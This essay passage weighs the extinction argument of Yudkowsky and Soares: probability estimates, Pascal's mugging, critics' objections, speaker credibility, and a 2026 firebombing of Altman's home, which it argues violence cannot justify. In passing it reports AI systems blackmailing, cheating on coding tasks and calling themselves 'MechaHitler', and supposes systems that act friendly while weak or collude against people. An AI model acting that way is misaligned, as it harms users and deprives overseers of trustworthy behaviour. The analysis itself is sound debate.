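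His first criticism can change the result a lot. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog decided that if ordinary training had failed, the problem must be harder than he had thought, and cut his confidence in the more sophisticated methods from 70 to 35 percent. His estimate of 2.6 percent would rise to 5.6 percent. If he also cut the chance of a timely shutdown from 60 to 30 percent, it would rise to 9.8 percent. These are still moderate opinions, but the last figure is nearly four times his own and close to the 11 percent threshold in the invented example.

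Harms also objects to counting a possible ban as a reason for calm. The first stage allows for the possibility that a global ban prevents superintelligence, and the fourth assumes that a fright might lead to one. A person who is deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how dangerous superintelligence would be without it. Leaving out both stages gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. If a ban also halved the 8 percent risk that Bentham's Bulldog sees from other uses of AI, the relevant total would be about 15 percent, and he would be on the other side of the imaginary threshold. (Both of his figures include futures in which people survive without power, so a strict count of deaths would give less.)

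The rule for multiplying probabilities is correct, even if misusing it is a fallacy. Yudkowsky and Harms show that moderate errors at several stages can multiply into a large error in the result. That is a good reason not to treat 2.6 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't justify an estimate close to 90 percent. Bentham's Bulldog says that a figure nearer 30 percent would not be crazy.

Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Harms describes somebody who assumes humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent feels about right for a year nobody can picture. That person ends up with a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone. The argument that humanity is doomed because it must solve many hard problems at once has the same structure. With a 95 percent chance of solving each of 20 problems, people would solve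 all 20 only 36 percent of the time. But a team that solved the first ten would probably be good at solving such problems, so its chance of solving each of the rest should be higher than 95 percent.

Harms does not expect readers to become as pessimistic as he is. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error, since a single book on a controversial subject shouldn't make anybody extremely confident. He also thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Reasonable readers can still hold a wide range of opinions, and the case for a ban has to work for readers in that range.

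### When a probability is too small to count

Including future generations creates another difficulty. If the people who might live over the next million years count as much as those alive now, trillions of lives could be at stake. An advocate could then justify a ban at almost any probability of extinction by assuming enough future people.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows what is wrong with this in a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for the wallet of Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that people should bet on God's existence. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. On average, then, he can expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

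The multiplication is correct, but something has gone wrong. The mugger can always promise enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt, so the evidence for his powers stops mattering. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the problem harder to dismiss by replacing the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. In this version, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect the future of humanity.

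Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" and thinks paying the mugger is a mistake. He has also told people who work on extinction risks not to argue from small probabilities of enormous effects. His case for a ban is consistent with this advice, because he thinks the probability of extinction is very high.

The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to someone who puts the risk at 1 percent either. A 2.6 percent risk is about 260 trillion times the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, the worry is unlikely to affect efforts against risks of one in ten, one in a hundred, or a few orders of magnitude less. People sensibly prepare for much less likely events. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry for the effective altruism community, notes that people sometimes misuse the term for anything with very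 high stakes, whatever the probability.

There is no exact point at which a probability becomes too small, but the invented example gives a way to notice when someone is relying on one that is. At a risk of one in 10,000, the ban would on average save 400,000 of the people now alive and the war would kill 40 million, so the ban would be a bad policy for ordinary reasons. An advocate could defend it only by claiming that extinction would mean the loss of at least 800 billion lives, nearly all of them in the future. Someone who raises the stakes this way whenever the probability falls is arguing like the mugger.

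The probability that matters here is the chance that the policy prevents extinction. Even if extinction were 50 percent likely, a campaign against it could be a Pascal's mugging if it had only one chance in a quadrillion of succeeding. On Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent estimate, the imaginary ban would have a 1.3 percent chance of preventing extinction, which is small but not absurd. One campaigner's chance of bringing about such a ban is far smaller. The encyclopedia entry compares work against extinction risks to voting, where most people accept that a small chance of affecting a large result can be worth some effort.

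At extremely small probabilities, nobody can tell whether a policy helps or harms. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* recalls the usual objection to Pascal's argument for religion, that many religions promise heaven to believers and the wrong choice might be punished. In the same way, somebody who worries about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that AI causes extinction should also worry about an equally small chance that the ban does. At 1 or 10 percent, people can look for evidence and change their estimates. But many people who say "maybe 1 percent" mean only that they can't rule it out, and might just as easily have said 0.01 percent. In the example with war as the only cost, 1 percent is exactly the threshold, and 0.01 percent is a hundred times below it.

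### A general who doubts it

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who supplied a blurb for the book, partly believes the message. In his full statement, which Soares prints in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he admits that his doubts about extinction may reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He thinks there is no better time to take prudent steps against the worst outcomes, because AI is changing so fast, and he finds proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" worth considering.

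He gives no probability, and his reasoning doesn't need a precise one. It starts from the possibility that he is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog shows how much that can matter when an estimate is low, since the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is 1 percent, but allows an 8 percent chance that it is zero and a 2 percent chance that it is 30 percent. Their overall estimate should then be 1.5 percent, half as much again as they started with, even though they think zero is four times as likely as 30 percent.

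Shanahan also speaks of guardrails and prudent steps, which could do much less harm than a worldwide ban. Less harmful measures are worth taking at lower probabilities. In the invented example, a measure that removed only a twentieth of the risk and caused a million deaths on average would be worthwhile for anyone whose p(doom) was above 0.25 percent. That would include many people who think extinction very unlikely, which is why some campaigners prefer to ask for less.

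His statement doesn't show that he would support the whole treaty. He doesn't mention airstrikes or a ban lasting decades, and someone with his doubts would have good reason to hesitate over both. Soares considers the favourable comments from Shanahan and other former officials a promising sign. They show that a doubter can read a book with that title and still take its proposals seriously, but not how many doubters would, because readers it put off were unlikely to write a blurb.

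## Why the message may not persuade people who reject the claim

Reviewers whom the book put off had different complaints, but most of these bear on a single objection to the extinction message. The severity of an outcome gives people a reason to prevent it only if they think it is likely enough to be worth preventing. Nearly everyone already agrees that human extinction would be about as bad as anything could be. Doubters dispute whether it will happen, and repeating how bad it would be does not address that doubt.

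Describing how terrible an outcome would be doesn't show that it is likely. Suppose a man warns a driver that a bridge will collapse under her car. She asks how he knows, and he describes the drop, the cold water and the children in the back seat. These matter if the bridge is unsafe, but they don't help her find out whether it is. Similarly, in the example of the imaginary ban, the number of lives saved depended on how many people were at risk and how likely they were to die, and describing the deaths more vividly wouldn't change either.

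The severity of the outcome can still get the attention of somebody who has never considered the danger, and it is why a 1 percent chance of extinction deserves more thought than a 1 percent chance of rain. But a person who has thought about it and still puts the risk at 1 percent needs evidence to raise that estimate to 10 percent. Yudkowsky wants policymakers to realise that their own children will die without a ban, but a policymaker who doubts the premise can't realise this and learns only that he believes it.

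The message may also make her harder to persuade. She may decide that the speaker has no evidence, that a premise which leads to airstrikes must be false, or that people who talk this way are unreliable or have something to sell.

### What reviewers found missing

Reason's reviewer calls the extinction premise an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and says Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments instead. The reviewer's most specific complaint is that they define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Anything intelligent enough is then bound to push the world around, so the reviewer thinks they have assumed what they needed to prove. Prediction is possible without steering, as when an economist understands a market without running it or Google Maps predicts a commute without clearing the traffic.

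The definition is a less serious problem than that. If "superintelligence" means something that steers, the premise concerns only machines that steer, and the reviewer is doubting whether anybody will build one. The reviewer argues that language models only predict text, and that engineers use traditional methods to design the parts that plan and act. That was already doubtful in 2025, when companies were training the models themselves to carry out tasks by rewarding them for success, and it describes the systems of 2026 even less accurately.

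In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three people at Mechanize, an AI company, ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems. They don't expect the pair to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. In the pair's chapter arguing for misalignment, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI named Mink, and effectively no empirical research. They compare the argument to theology because both involve long reasoning about an ultrapowerful being that nobody has observed.

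Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in their online supplement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots drove some users into delusion. They think such behaviour is to be expected if training gives AI systems alien drives. The Mechanize writers answer that all these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human drives better.

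They are right that the list doesn't show alien motives, but the extinction premise may not require them. A human who had the power of a superintelligence and was willing to blackmail people would be alarming enough. A better reply is that the behaviour is rare, though how reassuring that is depends on whether even one failure by a very powerful system would be unacceptable.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, since companies train chatbots until they sound friendly. The Mechanize writers compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign of a plot. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people know much more about why colleagues bake than about why a chatbot is polite. Still, anyone who treats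 a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence for a theory should treat its good behaviour as at least weak evidence against it.

Some people who fear AI have also complained that the argument lacks support. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier says she worries about superintelligence but thinks the book barely defends one of its main assumptions. That assumption is *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. By her count, it gets two sentences in the introduction. Yet she thinks the claim that humanity has only one try at alignment depends on fast takeoff, because if AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one.

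Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He and Soares hint at why in their supplement, where they compare AI systems to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once fully grown, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. They seem to think that a system may behave well because it is too weak to win, so its good behaviour doesn't reveal what it will do later.

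The Mechanize writers reply with the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which is far too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle range, where people will be able to observe problems and correct them. Both sides are extrapolating. Nobody has shown whether the failures people see in the middle range will resemble later ones, as the Mechanize writers' argument requires, or differ from them, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires.

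Kraus raises three open questions and finds Yudkowsky and Soares's answers more confident than their support justifies. He suggests that AI could help with alignment research. They reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. He also suggests that other AI systems could help people resist a hostile one. They reply that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Finally, he expects job losses, scams and other disruptions to alarm the public before superintelligence arrives. They reply that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus says it would take another book to assess.

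He is just as hard on confident sceptics. He thinks it is far too early for them to declare victory and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. That seems right, because a reader who finds all the gaps in the argument has good reason not to be 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but would need further reasons to settle on 1 percent.

Yudkowsky's TIME article had less room for argument than the book and made less of a case for its premise. One LessWrong reader complained that it asserted the extinction premise without arguing for it, and wondered whether Yudkowsky thought ordinary people couldn't follow the reasoning. Another reader supplied the missing steps: a system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal, power and resources help with most goals, and human values are so complicated that a small error in copying them could be disastrous.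 But one reply conceded that the article argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone and hardly argues that it would want to. TIME readers had no way of knowing that a longer argument existed.

Some readers may not have minded gaps in the article's argument. After jacquesthibs (2023) posted extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a commenter called lilly sent it to four friends who didn't work on AI. Two noticed missing links in the argument. One of them couldn't see why an AI would want people's atoms, and was reminded of Descartes' ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. All four still favoured slowing AI down or adding safeguards.

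Four friends of one forum user, lilly, are a small sample, and lilly doesn't say that any of them wanted a worldwide ban. Among their reasons, three mentioned that Yudkowsky or other experts knew far more about AI than they did, and one compared arguing with him to anti-vaxxers arguing with virologists. A missing argument does little harm with people who already consider the speaker an authority, but it does more with those who don't, and they are the people the message has most trouble reaching.

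### Reasoning backwards from the ban

Some readers conclude that the extinction premise must be false because they find the policy it leads to, a ban enforced by airstrikes, absurd. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, a response to the TIME article, comes close to this reasoning. It describes the billions of deaths that a war between the United States and China could cause, and ends by accusing Yudkowsky of inventing a monster. It also argues separately that the AI systems of the time were "stochastic parrots" with no mind of their own.

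It can be valid to reject a claim because something it implies is false. If rain always makes the street wet, and the street is dry, then it isn't raining. This works because anyone can check the street without first knowing whether it's raining. But people can seldom judge the ban without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone. Most of those who find it absurd do so because they already assume AI won't, so their argument assumes its conclusion.

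Other people would oppose the ban even if the premise were true, perhaps because they think it wrong to risk a nuclear war for any reason. They also can't use the ban's faults to judge whether superintelligence is deadly, because they don't think the ban follows from the premise.

Even a reader with independent grounds for rejecting the ban can choose which of the five premises to doubt. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the ban would be wrong. She can then think there is at most a 10 percent chance that all five premises are true. But she could still give the extinction premise a 50 percent chance, if she thought that, were it true, there would be only a 20 percent chance that the other four were all true too. She would firmly oppose the ban while thinking it as likely as not that superintelligence would kill everyone.

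An extreme conclusion can still be a reason to check the reasoning. If a mechanic hears a squeak and tells the owner to scrap the car, the owner should get a second opinion, because the mechanic has probably made a mistake. David Mathers made a similar point in the thread that jacquesthibs started, where he took the call for pre-emptive strikes as a warning against quick calculations that make crazy-sounding acts look best. Nick Laing replied to critics of the article that somebody who is 99 percent sure of doom could hardly ask for less. Mathers answered that people whose estimates are far from those of most experts should be cautious about acting on them in extreme ways, though he thought it much less bad to recommend such action to governments, which also hear from other experts. Laing was defending Yudkowsky's consistency, while Mathers questioned whether anyone should be so sure.

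In his review of the book, Scott Alexander suggests that many people follow a cruder rule, concluding that a claim must be false if it isn't obviously true and would inconveniently change everything. Few people would say this aloud, so they look for a more respectable reason, such as that no catastrophe has ever wiped out humanity. He admits to doing the same with the claim that falling sperm counts will leave couples unable to conceive naturally in about 20 years. He assumes that this is probably false, or that people can deal with it later.

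He gives one example of the habit working well and one of it working badly. Fears of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been far worse. The disaster never came, and the people who had dismissed those fears were right. When COVID was still confined to China, it was obvious to him that such a contagious virus would cause a pandemic, but the media kept calling the worry speculative. The United States was unprepared when the virus arrived, and panicked.

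The habit is partly reasonable, because alarms that call for changing everything have often been false. A listener who knows nothing else about a new one should start with a low estimate. She makes a mistake if she rejects the claim only because it is inconvenient, or if she refuses to look at evidence that this alarm is different. The past is also a poorer guide to extinction than to other disasters. Every earlier prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to observe one that came true.

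People who doubted COVID could change their minds once hospitals began to fill. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a similar moment with superintelligence, and Alexander agrees that the danger has to be prevented rather than reacted to. But he suggests that, to be convincing, advocates would need to spend less time explaining why AI is dangerous and more time explaining why people shouldn't apply their usual rule of ignoring such claims. The extinction message does nearly the reverse, because opening with everyone's death and a call for a worldwide ban makes the claim sound very much like the ones people have learned to ignore.

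Alexander doubts that any single sentence could justify an exception. He thinks it takes the kind of practical wisdom people use when they call an ambulance for blood pouring from their eyes but not for a twinge in the toe. A listener who can't judge the symptoms herself has to rely on someone who can.

### How the claim affects trust in the speaker

Suppose a speaker tells a listener that superintelligence would kill everyone. Before he spoke, she gave this claim a 1 percent chance of being true. All she knows about him is that he is either reliable or an alarmist, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A reliable speaker makes the claim if it is true and stays silent if it is false, while an alarmist makes it either way.

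In 200 such meetings, she would meet 100 reliable speakers and 100 alarmists, and the claim would be true in one meeting of each kind. The reliable speakers would make the claim only in the one meeting where it is true, while the alarmists would make it in all 100 of theirs, so she would hear it 101 times. It would be true in two of those 101 meetings, about 2 percent, and the speaker would be reliable in one, about 1 percent. Hearing the claim should therefore raise her belief in it from 1 to 2 percent and lower her trust in the speaker from 50 to 1 percent.

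Another listener starts out thinking the claim is 30 percent likely to be true. In her 200 meetings, 30 reliable speakers and 100 alarmists make the claim. It is true in 60 of those 130 cases (46 percent), and the speaker is reliable in 30 (23 percent).

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Belief after hearing it | Trust in the speaker afterwards (50% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 46% | 23% |
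| 90% | 95% | 47% |

A speaker who says that everyone will die loses very little credibility with people who already agree, but nearly all of it with people who don't. Repeating the message doesn't help, because trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers would both repeat it.

Hearing the claim from another person helps if the listener thinks that person reached it independently. Each independent speaker doubles the odds, so seven would raise the probability a listener gives the claim from 1 percent to 56 percent. Seven people who learned the argument from one another would have less effect because they aren't independent. Collier thinks that most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky, directly or indirectly.

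The lost trust also makes the speaker less convincing about other things. Suppose he tells the first listener that an AI company skipped its safety tests, which she had thought 30 percent likely. If he said only that, her estimate would rise to 46 percent. If he also told her that superintelligence would kill everyone, it would stay at about 30 percent. Saving the extinction claim for last would make no difference, because she would then reconsider everything he had already told her.

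Real listeners know more than this, and there are more than two kinds of speaker. A speaker can be careful and sincere but still mistaken. Speakers can also give arguments, and a listener who can check them has less need to trust the speaker. This is why a lack of supporting arguments and a loss of trust make each other worse.

Collier's history of Yudkowsky's views gives a listener some reason to think he would make the claim whatever the evidence. In 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, he argued that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. In 2025, he and Soares argued that AI is dangerous partly because engineers grow it instead of designing it. His conclusion was the same even though the method of building AI had changed completely. That may mean the evidence doesn't affect his conclusion, or only that there are two good arguments for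 it. But Yudkowsky has changed his mind about important things. He set out to build superintelligence before he tried to stop it, and Collier credits him with admitting he had been wrong to doubt neural networks, the kind of system that companies now train.

Even if the premise is true, it may come to look like a false alarm. In the thread on the TIME article, Brian Tomasik worried that if AI kept progressing for a few years and nothing terrible happened, people would assume the doomsayers had overreacted, and the next warning would be harder to give. A few years without disaster don't refute a claim about a machine that nobody has built yet, but many people who know only the book's title will treat them as evidence against it.

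jacquesthibs feared that other people would share the loss. He was working on the same problem, wasn't as convinced of doom as Yudkowsky, and expected the article to make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. A day later he was less sure. The article had attracted far more attention than he expected, Jeff Bezos had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and he could imagine it leading to much more investment in alignment.

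### Who gains from the warning

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development. Their companies were building the technology they warned about, which gave doubters another reason to distrust the warning.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the risk can be real and the warning can still work as advertising. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for a trillion-dollar stock-market launch. Investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history, and an AI that could end civilisation could surely also do routine office work. He says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

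Talk of superintelligence has attracted people who wanted to build it. Reason repeats the book's account of how DeepMind's founders met their first big funder at a MIRI event, and adds that Altman says Yudkowsky got him interested in artificial general intelligence. It is less clear that predictions of extinction please investors. AI stocks fell during September's round of warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and names empowerment and efficiency as their themes. The companies' advertisements show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, though they could be expected to mention extinction if it helped sell the product.

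Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, reports the fall in stocks and makes a different charge. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently lets them avoid dealing with the harm their technology already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to datacenters and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Some researchers have tested her claim about what people pay attention to in experiments, but that claim has no bearing on whether the extinction premise is true. As Alexander complains, proof of one danger is not evidence against another, and AI could be doing harm now and also be on course to kill everyone.

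Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why anyone treats the industry's employees as authorities on whether AI will kill everyone. He thinks Silicon Valley has long cultivated a myth of geniuses who create things nobody else can understand, and that predictions of doom fit this myth as well as promises of paradise do. He objects more to this framing of the debate than to any particular probability. His main example is Jacob Coxon's resignation, which he thinks set off that autumn's alarm.

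In September 2026, Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

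The charge of salesmanship fits Coxon badly. He reportedly left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he would have given up stock whose value the sales pitch was supposed to raise. He could have had other motives, such as wanting attention, but he wasn't trying to get rich from Anthropic's stock.

Serazio quotes Coxon's denial and replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. The warning may have that effect even if Coxon meant every word, but its effect on a share price doesn't show whether he is right. Ball's objection is stronger. Giving up money is good evidence that a person believes what he is saying, but a sincere alarmist would give it up too. Coxon was also a junior researcher, and knowing how to build a system does not make someone an expert on how it would affect the world.

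Yudkowsky and Soares are even less likely to be advertising AI companies, since their policy would destroy much of those companies' value and MIRI sells no AI. The people at Mechanize who call the premise unfalsifiable do earn their living from AI, and they write that their critics think their work will destroy the world. That gives them a motive to reject the premise, but it doesn't make their arguments any worse.

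A speaker's motives matter most when the listener has only his word to go on. If she thinks an executive would warn of extinction whether or not he believed in it, his warning is not evidence for or against the premise. If she put the risk at 10 percent before he spoke, she should still put it at 10 percent afterwards.

### How people retold the airstrike sentence

VICE printed the airstrike passage from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in full. But it wrote in its headline that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI, and in its article that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that kept doing the research. He had proposed conventional strikes and accepted some risk of nuclear war, which is alarming but different from threatening a nuclear attack. Futurism put the words "bomb datacenters" in its article's URL and wrote that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary".

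The short version leaves out the international agreement and no longer makes clear that a government would do the bombing. One LessWrong reader worried that, because simple messages spread faster than complicated ones, people would picture a lone individual bombing datacenters instead of a coalition enforcing a treaty.

Some of the criticism was fair. Mathers pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan covered countries that had never signed the agreement, so his defenders understated it by calling it a treaty "with teeth". VICE's writer argued that an American airstrike on a Chinese datacenter would start a war, which is a reasonable objection to the policy and doesn't depend on misquoting anyone.

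The sentence brought the article publicity, but it also gave people something to discuss besides the extinction premise. Readers in the forum thread spent much of their time debating whether the proposal amounted to violence and whether Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria showed that such strikes needn't lead to war. The shortened version also makes the premise easier to dismiss. People who judge the premise by the policy it leads to will find "bomb the datacenters" stranger than a proposal that includes inspections and sanctions. Someone who knows nothing else about Yudkowsky may take him for an alarmist before hearing any of his arguments.

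The dispute resumed in 2026 after an attack on Altman's property. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated the sentence with John Alioto, an AI engineer who considers it violent rhetoric that helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira thinks it only describes how any strictly enforced treaty must work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes calling for a law from calling for individual acts of violence. He argues that people can predict how a law will be enforced against them and avoid this by obeying it.

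## Whether the claim justifies violence

The attack on Altman's property also led critics to argue that anyone who really believes the extinction premise ought to approve of violence against the people building AI. This is a more serious charge than accusing advocates of violent rhetoric. If the critics are right, the extinction message gives listeners a reason to attack someone, however often the speaker asks them to stay peaceful.

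### The attack on 10 April 2026

Prosecutors say that early that morning Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was hurt in either incident. The authorities say he wrote a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other AI executives, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story. They say he wrote in it that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example.

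He had also published six long posts on Substack since January. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man", which compares building AI to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation. The post presents a "Warrior" who will kill as well as die for his ideas as a model to follow.

His known links to campaign groups are slight. PauseAI says he joined its public forum about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and had no other part in the group. He reportedly called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the revolt in *Dune* that a LessWrong commenter had invoked in 2023. None of his messages openly called for violence, but in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes a similar exchange on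 the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices. By Stop AI's account, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told it would, and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026). He also faces federal charges over the firebomb and an unregistered gun. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been in acute psychosis during the attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at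 OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A preliminary hearing was then due on 19 August.

### The charge of inconsistency

A newsletter article, Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, makes the critics' case at length. It counts two attacks on Altman that weekend, although OpenAI said the second incident, a shooting near his property, had nothing to do with him. Its main argument doesn't depend on the number of attacks:

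1. The greater a harm is, the more extreme the acts that are justified to prevent it.
2. Human extinction is the greatest harm there could be.
3. So people who believe AI will cause extinction should think even violence justified, at least once peaceful methods have failed.
4. The people who say they believe this condemn violence.
5. So they are inconsistent.

Dossier accepts that the condemnations seem sincere, but concludes that the believers have not faced what their own beliefs imply and that their ideology puts no limit on what a person may do. It traces the first premise to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, and says most people in AI safety openly embrace this view. It asks what they will do if coalitions and elections fail, and claims that none of the prominent ones has answered.

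The first premise leaves out whether the act would help, which matters to utilitarians as much as the size of the harm. If an act changes the probability of extinction from *p* to *q*, it saves (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion lives on average. An attack that leaves the probability unchanged therefore saves no lives on average. If the attack makes a treaty less likely, *q* is larger than *p*, and the high stakes become a reason against it. An attack that raised the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point would cause 80,000 deaths on average.

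A utilitarian who is certain of extinction can therefore condemn violence without contradicting herself, as long as she thinks it would do no good. Someone who isn't a utilitarian can reject the first premise, that a larger benefit automatically permits a worse act. Most people already reject it, since they think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs.

People often hold grave beliefs and stay peaceful without anyone calling them insincere. Many Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and nearly all of them campaign and vote instead of attacking clinics. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people after 1945 who expected their families to die in a nuclear war. They worked for agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and did not attack the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would have done nothing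 about the pressure on every country to get the bomb.

### Yudkowsky's practical reply

Yudkowsky answers the critics mainly by denying that violence could prevent extinction. A halt to AI development has to hold everywhere, and companies and researchers can replace one another. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. If a researcher on the verge of a discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make a similar discovery within months. He invites critics to imagine reading that he has been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and asks whether they would conclude that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

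He compares the believer to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure the cancer, and the wickedness of the act doesn't make it any more useful. One reader of the post objected that an attacker doesn't choose a victim at random, but picks someone he thinks is helping to cause the disaster. The reader suggested imagining a parent who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from returning. Smokers have some connection with cancer in general, but killing them would do nothing for this child. This comparison is better, and it shows how much the argument depends on the claim that people in the industry are replaceable.

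An attack makes other governments less willing to listen to the people the attacker seems to represent, which undermines a campaign that needs the consent of voters and several great powers. A critic could reply that an attack might at least gain a little time, as a national ban would, but a ban can also win over other governments.

He also distinguishes the force behind his treaty from an attack like the one on Altman's home, because people can predict when the law will use force and avoid it by obeying. He admits that a law can be very unjust, but thinks that being able to avoid its penalties matters a great deal to the people living under it. Nobody can avoid violence if any stranger may punish them under his own rules. He wants Altman to live under a law against building superintelligence, like everybody else, and otherwise to have no fear of violence, "nor fire in the night".

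Another reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that the English Parliament was defending rules that Charles I was breaking when it fought him, and that many states punish people capriciously. This is a reasonable correction to the theory, but it doesn't justify firebombing a house, because the attacker answers to no one and his next victim can't know what rule to follow.

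Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that the extinction premise must be false because someone might use it to justify violence. That argument is another case of reasoning backwards from an unwelcome conclusion.

### Evidence that violence fails

Yudkowsky writes, without naming a study, that movements committed to nonviolence statistically achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police. In the replies, a reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but put the chance that violent ones backfire at only 40 percent. The review didn't cover armed uprisings, but the reader thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising.

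Others doubted the evidence. One argued that violent movements that succeed tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards, and that few academics would want to write or approve a paper showing that violence works. Someone also cited the American revolutionaries, and a reader answered that Yudkowsky's condition about functioning police excludes revolutions of that period.

The doubts are fair, but an example of successful violence supports the critics only if its aim was comparable. Some violent groups have seized power or driven out a government. Advocates of a ban, however, need rival governments to trust one another enough to accept inspections for decades, and it is hard to see how frightening an executive would help. This goal makes violence even more likely to fail than the general research suggests.

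### The moral reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, agrees in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would fail, but adds that it would be immoral even if it worked. He allows no exceptions. This answers Dossier's question about what believers should do if politics fails, because in Mowshowitz's view they still may not attack anyone.

He also explains that advocates so often talk about whether such violence would work because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong, and people tend to argue for the less obvious point. He objects to critics who hear "it wouldn't work" and infer that the speaker would commit violence if it did, since a person can call a bank robbery a stupid plan without approving of a clever one.

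Yudkowsky chose the practical reply on purpose. He writes that a moral reply would convince some good people but not others, and that "It would not work" answers all of them. The practical reply is sensible if he hopes to reach someone who has already decided that ordinary morality no longer applies, and it is enough to rebut the charge of inconsistency.

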